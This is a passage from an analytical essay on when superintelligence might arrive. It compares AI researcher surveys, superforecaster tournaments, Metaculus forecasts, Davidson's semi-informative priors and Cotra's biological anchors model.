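Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two sets of answers differ. The order of the questions may explain it. Before giving a date for full automation, participants estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a difficult case in mind. People answering about "every task" got no such prompt and may have pictured a generally capable machine without considering whether it could do the hardest work. If so, the full-automation answers reflect more thought about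 the definition, and the HLMI answers are really about something easier.

Some evidence favours the shorter estimate. The researchers also asked people how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they began working in it. If someone had seen a quarter of that progress in ten years, the rest would take at most another thirty at a steady pace. The median projection for reaching human level was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This calculation ignores acceleration, and in 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, against 17% who said the first half. However, each projection covers only one area, and a machine would need to reach human level in all of them. Estimating how much of an unsolved problem has been solved is also not much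 easier than guessing when it will be solved.

### Who answers

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was about 10%, down from 21% in 2016. People who find the future of AI fascinating are more likely to complete a long questionnaire about it than people who find the subject silly, so respondents may take HLMI more seriously than non-respondents.

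Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. Comparing response rates does help, because an imbalance between groups with different expectations would distort the result. In each of the first three surveys, for example, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with degrees from North America. But the survey team can compare response rates only by characteristics it can find out about people who never replied. Two researchers of the same seniority from the same country can differ greatly in how seriously they take HLMI, and that might determine whether they reply.

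The invitations probably also under-represent staff at the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers at academic venues, where Portfolio reports that these companies have been publishing less. Company staff seem to hold different opinions from academics. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth.

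Company researchers see the newest systems first, which is a reason to trust their forecasts more, but they also have money and careers tied to rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may already include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Adding more company staff would probably make the predicted dates earlier, but it is much less clear whether it would make them more accurate.

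The survey answers may also be out of date. AI Impacts published them 21 months after collecting them in December 2024. Since the HLMI date had moved by five years between October 2023 and December 2024, a new survey could well produce another date.

### From human-level machines to superintelligence

In all four survey rounds so far, the main dates are for when machines will outdo human workers. Grace and colleagues used three questions about an "intelligence explosion" to ask about the step beyond that. Each participant in 2023 received one of the three, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

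Surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked AI researchers whether this argument is broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was an "even chance" (41–60%). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a fuller breakdown for 2016, when 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

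The median respondent also saw a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within 2 years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

The remaining question comes closest to superintelligence. Participants estimated the chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist 2 years and 30 years after HLMI. The median answers were 10% and 50% in 2016, and 10% and 60% in both 2022 and 2023. Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question about a weaker kind of HLMI and got 10% and 75%, or 5% and 50% from the most-cited authors. Across a decade and several groups of researchers, the typical answer has been that superintelligence probably wouldn't follow human-level AI within two years, but had about an even chance, or somewhat better, of following within thirty.

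Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey* (2023), calls the 10% figure absurd. He argues that a machine built completely differently from a person is unlikely to be only *slightly* better at everything, so AI would be vastly better than humans on the day HLMI arrived. The definition of HLMI doesn't strictly require this, but he is probably right because AI's abilities are so uneven.

The most likely explanation for the low figure is that many respondents imagined a machine roughly as good as a person and gave the HLMI date for that, despite HLMI's demanding written definition. They would then reasonably expect superintelligence to take much longer. This would also help explain why the date for full automation is so much later. If so, the HLMI dates are closer to forecasts of AGI, and it would be a mistake to read 2042 as the year by which researchers give even odds of superintelligence.

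The 2023 survey gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance of vastly superhuman AI within 30 years after HLMI. Multiplying the two gives at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077, with the same reservations about multiplying medians as before. For the same calculation to reach 50% by 2100, HLMI would need about an 83% chance of arriving by 2070. The averaged curve probably doesn't rise that fast, because some respondents expect HLMI to take very long. But if HLMI arrives in the 2040s, superintelligence has more than fifty years to follow before the century ends, and the 60% figure covers only the first thirty. These answers are consistent with roughly even odds of superintelligence by 2100, and the newer HLMI date raises the odds a little.

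In the latest survey, the estimated chance of full automation reaches 50% only in 2098. If superintelligence could arrive only after full automation, its chance of existing by 2100 would be at most about 50%. But superintelligence doesn't require robots or cheap machines. Respondents in 2023 expected wiring a house to be among the last tasks AI would master, and a superintelligence could exist before any machine can do that.

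## When do forecasters expect superintelligence?

AI researchers know the technology, but few of them have had their forecasts scored. Superforecasters, by contrast, earned the name by making unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within a couple of years. As with the researchers, organisers have usually asked them about AGI rather than superintelligence, so a date for superintelligence again has to come from combining answers. However, the forecasting platform Metaculus has a question on superintelligence itself.

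### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, revised their forecasts over four stages and wrote down their reasons.

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate long-range forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could earn money for arguments that persuaded others, for accurate short-range forecasts and for predicting other participants' answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and two colleagues recommended the last method, called reciprocal scoring, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) for questions that nobody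 can score in time. If each forecaster expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to match them is to look for it too. But the method rewards forecasters for agreeing even when they share a mistake. A forecaster with good private reasons to expect AGI early would have a financial reason not to say so if she thought the others would be cautious.

For AGI, the organisers asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that it exists. This saved them from writing a list of tests, but it made the forecast partly about Bostrom. One team mentioned the difficulty of convincing him as a reason for a low probability. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

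| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

These figures are out of date, because participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI experts' row is based on five people's forecasts.

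Even the lowest figure for 2100 is well above 50%, but it is for AGI, not superintelligence. If AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by then only if it has at least a 67% chance of following AGI in time. With the experts' 85% for AGI, the chance of superintelligence following in time would have to be at least 59%.

In the teams' written reasons, some forecasters projected forward from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others looked back over 75 years of AI research and its many predictions that hadn't come true on time. The second group also expected the last part of the work to be the hardest. One team compared AI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the effort.

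Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views on existential threats. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

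The participants' own answers didn't fit together well either. After the tournament, the institute sent them a follow-up survey, with no teamwork or payment for accuracy. The median superforecaster in the survey gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, whereas the tournament answers imply about 42% for that year, if the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2100. The survey defined AGI differently, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation, which may well be a higher bar than Bostrom's agreement. But the change of definition can't explain the answers about economic growth. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, so some superforecasters must have contradicted themselves.

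The experts were also an unusual group. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cite figures from the full report showing that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. By the same figures, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement work on risks from AI. Some of the gap between the two groups' dates may therefore come from who was willing to spend four months on the subject.

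### The expert panel in 2026

In April and May 2026, the institute put its two-part question to its standing panel of experts (AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists) and superforecasters. It used its demanding definition of AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

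Because these years are conditional, neither is an even-odds date. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

| Year | Experts' chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if that column rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. For the superforecasters, the overall chance is about 40% by 2047. Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, as with the researcher surveys.

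A system that met this definition would be remarkable, since no human is an excellent lawyer, engineer and accountant at once. It would still fall short of superintelligence, because it need not beat the best people in any of those jobs. For superintelligence to have even odds of arriving this century, it would need a 62.5% chance of following AGI before the century ended. Surveyed researchers put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI at about 60%, and if AGI arrived on the experts' median date, fifty years of the century would remain. The panel's answers therefore narrowly fit the century claim, but only when combined with the surveyed researchers' estimate for the step from AGI to superintelligence.

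Since the 2022 tournament, superforecasters have raised their estimates for AGI by mid-century far more than their estimates for 2100. In 2022 they gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050. In 2026 they gave it about 40% by 2047, on a definition that looks at least as strict. Their figure for 2100 rose only from 75% to 80%. The questions and many of the forecasters were different, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but it suggests that superforecasters now expect AGI earlier in the century without being much surer that it will arrive by 2100.

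The panel also forecast how much AI will affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance, and superforecasters 8.5%. A widely used superintelligence would presumably reach level 10, so most of the panel seems to think one is possible but unlikely by 2040.

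The heads of AI companies have predicted much faster progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of such predictions. It also found that only about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, while the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

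The institute asked its panel what share of them would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI writes prizewinning novels and compresses years of research into days. The panel's answer was 23%. This is widely misreported as a 23% chance that the scenario will happen by 2030. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* makes this mistake. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose the scenario, and that they would be mistaken, would also have answered 23%. The institute has since reworded its report.

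The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. It covers catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, but gives no new date for AGI.

### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, which publishes the crowd's median. Its two main AI questions each list tests that an AI system must pass. The user Anthony (2020) set the easier list in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on common-sense language puzzles and school-level mathematics, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

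For "general AI", the Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who are trying to identify the machine. According to the copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions and be able to direct a robot to assemble a detailed model Ferrari. As with HLMI, a superintelligence with no robot to control might not meet these criteria.

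In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. Forecasters put the middle half of their probability between September 2026 and November 2029 for weakly general AI, and between March 2028 and October 2036 for general AI. The start of the first range had already passed, so they gave at least a one-in-four chance that someone had already announced a qualifying system.

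| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. Hadshar reports that when the 2022 tournament closed, the crowd expected general AI in 2040. In February 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2030. By June 2026, it had moved later, to 2033, and it then moved more than two years earlier in four months. AI systems were improving throughout, so the later dates can't simply mean that progress had stopped.

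Some of the movement may reflect doubts about the tests. A team in the 2022 tournament pointed out that if researchers lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge*, nobody may ever check whether an AI can learn it. On Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, a commenter on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave that game and the requirement for one unified system as reasons to bet against it. The same page shows an earlier Metaculus median of 18 October 2025, and the question was still open after that date. That is only mild evidence against the crowd, which had given even odds of this happening.

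*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is the forecasting question most closely related to superintelligence. The median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 42 months in November 2024, 33 months a year later and 28 months in October 2026. The middle half of the latest forecast runs from about 8 months to almost ten years.

Adding the median wait of 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before Metaculus' date for general AI. This sum is too early because the wait could be much longer than 28 months but not much shorter, which makes the median of the total later than the sum of the medians. If the two waits are independent, the published ranges imply a median date for superintelligence of roughly 2031 or 2032. The robot test may explain some of the remaining discrepancy, and so may the difference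 in forecasters, since about 1,800 people forecast weakly general AI and only 357 forecast the wait.

Even the corrected date is decades earlier than any date implied by the expert panel's answers. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to forecast the months until superintelligence. Forecasts can also differ because one reports a mean and another a median. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses Metaculus' criteria, gave a mean year of about 2036. This doesn't necessarily contradict Metaculus' median of 2032 or 2033 at the time.

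### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
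| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In 2022, experts had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, and superforecasters had expected it in 2035.

The superforecasters got the pace of AI wrong. Their probabilities implied at most a 2.3% chance that all four outcomes would happen, since the whole set can't be more likely than its least likely member. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance would have been about one in 32,000, but they clearly weren't, because the same advances in language models helped with all four.

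The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as they did. Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but not more accurate than extending the trend.

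The later panel seems to be making the same kind of mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) suggests that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled human. In the spring of 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the panel's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

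These errors are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they are weaker evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2100. Suppose AI is progressing towards AGI twice as fast as the superforecasters assumed in 2022. The 21% chance they gave for 2050, then 28 years away, would apply to 2036, and their 75% for 2100 would apply to 2061. Most of the probability was already within the century, so faster progress mainly moves it earlier. The remaining 25% covers possibilities such as a missing breakthrough, a lasting ban or a catastrophe that ends research, and doubling the speed of progress on mathematics tests does little to rule those out.

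Skill at short-range questions also may not carry over to an event that will happen at most once. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates or to events unlike anything in their experience. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how much risk of catastrophe they saw by 2100, so their scores couldn't identify the better long-range thinkers. The same difficulty applies to forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive.

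Good forecasters can also disagree widely about the near future while nearly agreeing about the century. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, while the tournament superforecasters gave it 1%. For arrival by 2100, Samotsvety gave 81% and the superforecasters gave 75%. Samotsvety used a different definition of AGI and made its forecast after ChatGPT's release, so part of the 2030 gap isn't real disagreement.

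The tournament's next scores are due in 2030, and one question is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five AI experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' view by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

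## Why expect superintelligence within the century at all?

Surveys and forecasts record what people believe, and those people may be wrong. Several arguments for superintelligence by 2100 do not depend on forecasts or on the latest AI models. They are based instead on the human brain, the history of technology, or the cost of computing.

### Brains as proof of possibility

The human brain is a physical object, so matter can be arranged to be generally intelligent. It runs on about 20 watts, and evolution produced it without any understanding of intelligence. Engineers could in principle build a generally intelligent machine too, unless living tissue does something no machine can copy, as a few critics believe.

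Brains prove only that human-level intelligence is possible. Machines might exceed it because many of the brain's limits come from biology. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles. A baby's brain has to be small enough to fit through the birth canal, while a data centre can fill several buildings. A physicist needs about 25 years of education and can't transfer her knowledge directly to anyone else, but a developer can copy a trained AI model onto thousands of machines.

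These advantages don't all count equally towards superintelligence. A machine that thought exactly like a good physicist, but a thousand times faster, would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. But the physicist could eventually have had all the same ideas, so it is debatable whether speed alone would make the machine "much smarter" than the best human brains, as Bostrom's 1998 definition requires. A thousand copies would be more like a company, which that definition excludes. The clearest route past human ability is a larger or better-designed mind. The evidence that one is possible is indirect. Evolution favoured brains that helped people to have surviving children, and larger brains needed more food and made births more dangerous. It would be a strange coincidence if those pressures had produced the highest intelligence that physics allows.

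Knowing that superintelligence is possible, however, isn't enough to estimate when it will arrive. The Sun is proof that nuclear fusion releases energy, yet physicists have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s and still haven't supplied electricity to a grid. Birds were proof that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but nobody flew a powered aeroplane until 1903. To argue that superintelligence is probable by 2100, one also needs some idea of how long such projects take or what they require.

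### How long ambitious research takes

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate when AGI might arrive while ignoring almost everything about how AI works. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year she learns how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked how likely she should think AGI is by a given year.

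He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes at the outset that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is then 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

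Laplace's rule is far too optimistic for research projects. It implies that people at the Dartmouth workshop should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's starting chance of 1/2 with a much lower one, 1/*N*. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success after *n* failed years is 1/(*N* + *n*). He prefers a first-year chance of 1/300. After 70 failed years, up to the end of 2026, the chance of success in 2027 is 1/370, so the chance of another failure is 369/370. If 2027 also fails, the chance of failure in 2028 is 370/371, and so on up to 442/443 in 2100. Nearly everything cancels when you multiply these 74 fractions, leaving 369/443. The chance of success by 2100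 is 1 − 369/443, or about 17%.

The starting chance has to come from comparisons with other projects. Davidson thinks the most relevant are ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. To allow for failures, which the list leaves out, he puts the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300. He also considers how often technology has transformed work and society, and how quickly mathematicians settle well-known conjectures. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. The table applies his formula to several starting chances.

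| First-year chance | Basis | Chance of AGI by 2100, if none by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Optimistic view of past research projects | 38% |
| 1/100 | Top of Davidson's preferred range | 30% |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | 24% |
| 1/300 | Cautious view of past research projects | 17% |
| 1/1000 | Bottom of his preferred range | 6% |

Seventy years of failure lower the annual chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected the project to take centuries shouldn't be very surprised that it hasn't finished yet. The same record counts much more against people who were confident at the start. Even Laplace's far too optimistic starting chance of 1/2 now gives only a 51% chance of success by 2100.

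### Counting effort instead of years

A year with ten thousand AI researchers should count for more than a year with fifty. In another version of the model, Davidson therefore counts each 1% increase in total research to date as one trial. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, gets the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half years in a field growing at 4.3%. This raises his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

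If the field kept growing that fast for the rest of the century, the 17% for 2100 would rise to about 28%. But the field would then have more than 2,000 times as many researchers as today, which is hardly possible unless most of them are machines.

Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system as one attempt to build AGI. That computation has grown much faster than research. Computation became about 100 billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, and OpenAI spent around $4.6 million on the computation to train GPT-3. This method gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate is higher partly because it gives half the weight to versions that start counting only once computers were roughly as powerful as brains, which makes the earlier failures nearly irrelevant.

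His published estimates combine the three ways of counting and leave some probability for AGI being impossible:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on counting years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on counting research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on counting computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
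| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the central estimate for 2050 at about 11%. It wrongly gives the first-year chance as 4%, which is close to Davidson's estimate for 2036 when he counts years.

The model treats AGI as a single breakthrough, but it may need many separate ones. Davidson tested this possibility by requiring several independent successes. If the chance over the first hundred years stays the same, early success becomes less likely and later success slightly more likely. With two required breakthroughs, the figure for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%. Someone who thinks AGI needs unusually many breakthroughs should also lower the hundred-year chance.

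A commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement of the work pointed out that the same odds should apply to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or extending life faster than people age. Davidson had considered this problem. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies, and each has a 1/300 chance per year, one should succeed about every thirty years, which is perhaps a little fast but not absurd. At 1/50 each, one would succeed every five years, which is a good reason to distrust the top row of the first table.

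The model's greatest weakness is that it deliberately excludes all evidence about how close AI has come to human ability, which Davidson accepts may be the most important evidence available. His figures are a starting point for someone who hasn't looked at AI yet.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, did look at how developers build AI. Her 2020 draft, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, predicts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the draft, suggests that such software would probably need to be about as smart as humans. Epoch AI explains that Cotra treats computation as the key bottleneck, so her forecast depends on when developers can afford enough of it.

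Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used quantities from biology as anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years, which is about 10²⁴ operations if the brain performs 10¹⁵ per second, the median estimate in another Open Philanthropy report. The highest is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution that led to human intelligence, about 10⁴¹ operations.

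The anchors in between are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain. They vary with how long the AI must act before it finds out whether it did well. If that takes seconds, each attempt uses little computation and the AI can learn from huge numbers of them, but if it takes years, every attempt uses a lot. Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

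Next, she estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement. Her main evidence was that a program needed 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012 to recognise images equally well, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly measure their progress on something nobody has trained.

Cotra then tentatively projected that computation would become about 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and that by 2036 a developer would spend as much as $100 billion on one training run. Dividing the spending by the price gives the amount of computation a developer can afford in a given year. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the probability she assigned to it needing that much computation or less.

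Hadshar reports that the resulting curve reaches about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra thought it was too high for the near future, when developers might have the computation but lack the data or the time for testing, and too low for the late century, because by then someone would probably have found a completely different path. Hadshar also replaced some of Cotra's inputs with the much more cautious forecasts of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. This lowered the result to about 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100, which is still above even odds for the century.

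In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her estimate changed because she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. Her cumulative probability rises by nearly four percentage points a year in the late 2030s, but by only one point a year in the 2040s. This slowdown makes sense if success depends on a burst of spending, since companies can multiply their budgets by ten only a few times before they run out of money.

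### What the anchors got wrong

Cotra's largest known error was in the part she had studied least. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), another Astral Codex Ten post, describes how John Crox checked the forecasts against Epoch AI's data and projections. Developers were using about 3.6 times as much computation each year, and better algorithms made it about 3 times as effective. Together, these multiply "effective computation" by 10.7 a year. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, and her inputs imply total growth of roughly 2.4 times a year. (The post gives the expected rate as 3.6, but that is its figure for the measured growth in computation alone.)

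Small differences in growth rate matter a great deal over many years. Suppose that in 2020 the largest training run fell short of the requirement by a factor of a trillion. Developers would close the gap in about 2052 at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, or in about 2032 at 10.7 times a year.

Critics also attacked the anchors themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation reveals little about what an AI would need, because new methods could change the requirement completely. Nobody could have built an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but many people could by 1920. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that methods have not changed in this way since 2020 and that progress has mostly followed existing trends. It also reports that removing the strangest anchors barely changes the result, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out.

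Another problem with the evolutionary anchor is that it counts the computation inside animals' nervous systems but leaves out the world they lived in. Repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating enough of that world for intelligence to be useful, which might take far more computation than simulating the brains.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the whole model depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. The numbers support this. If prices kept falling until 2100 at the rate Cotra projected up to 2036, $100 billion would then buy nearly 10³⁸ operations. Even without better algorithms, that is a hundred trillion times the lowest anchor and about a thousandth of the highest. If prices stopped falling in 2036, the same money would buy fewer than 10³⁰ operations, and much more would depend on better algorithms.

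Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that the model uses single values for important inputs and so understates the uncertainty. Partly because these inputs are fixed, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect.

*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method but still finds it useful for setting rough limits on the date. That use is reasonable for the century claim, which needs an upper limit much more than a precise year. The method assumes, as Bostrom's 1998 hardware forecast did, that someone will work out how to use the computation. Cotra's case was stronger than Bostrom's because by 2020 neural networks had repeatedly improved when developers trained them with more computation, which was not true of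 any general method in 1998.

### Extrapolating economic growth

Another argument for a dramatic change this century is based on the history of the world economy rather than AI research. Farming societies took many centuries to double their output, while the modern world economy doubles in about 25 years. When Davidson weighted past years by economic growth, the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as about 220 modern years.

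A common explanation is that growth led to more growth, because more people had more ideas and better technology could feed more people. If growth sped up again by as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, output would double every few years or faster. It is hard to imagine what could cause such growth other than machines that can do most of the work of invention.

But curves like this can fail badly. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve showed the world's population becoming infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow about a decade later. As people became richer they had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors at the same rate.

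AI could restore the feedback, because a company can spend its profits on more computers, and those computers could do research. That works only if AI can do research about as well as people, which is most of what the argument was meant to show. The growth record therefore makes a transformation this century seem less outlandish, but it adds little to the probability of superintelligence. Forecasters also disagree widely about future economic growth. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 19% chance that growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 3%.

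### More than one route

Superintelligence could arrive even if today's approach to machine learning fails. Scientists might scan a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer, an approach called whole brain emulation. The copy would start at human level, but its owners could speed it up, duplicate it and experiment with changes to its structure. People might also use genetic selection or brain implants to produce more capable researchers, who would then build the AI that others couldn't.

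The alternatives, brain emulation and genetic selection, both look slow. Researchers mapped the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly's roughly 140,000 in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring map leaves out much of what determines how each one behaves. With genetic selection, a child born in 2035 wouldn't start a research career until about 2060. There is still time for either to work this century, so both matter much more to forecasts for 2100 than to forecasts for 2040.

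Combining the routes' chances of success as if they were independent can be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three routes has a 40% chance of success by 2100. If they were independent, all three would fail with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, and at least one would succeed with probability of about 78%.

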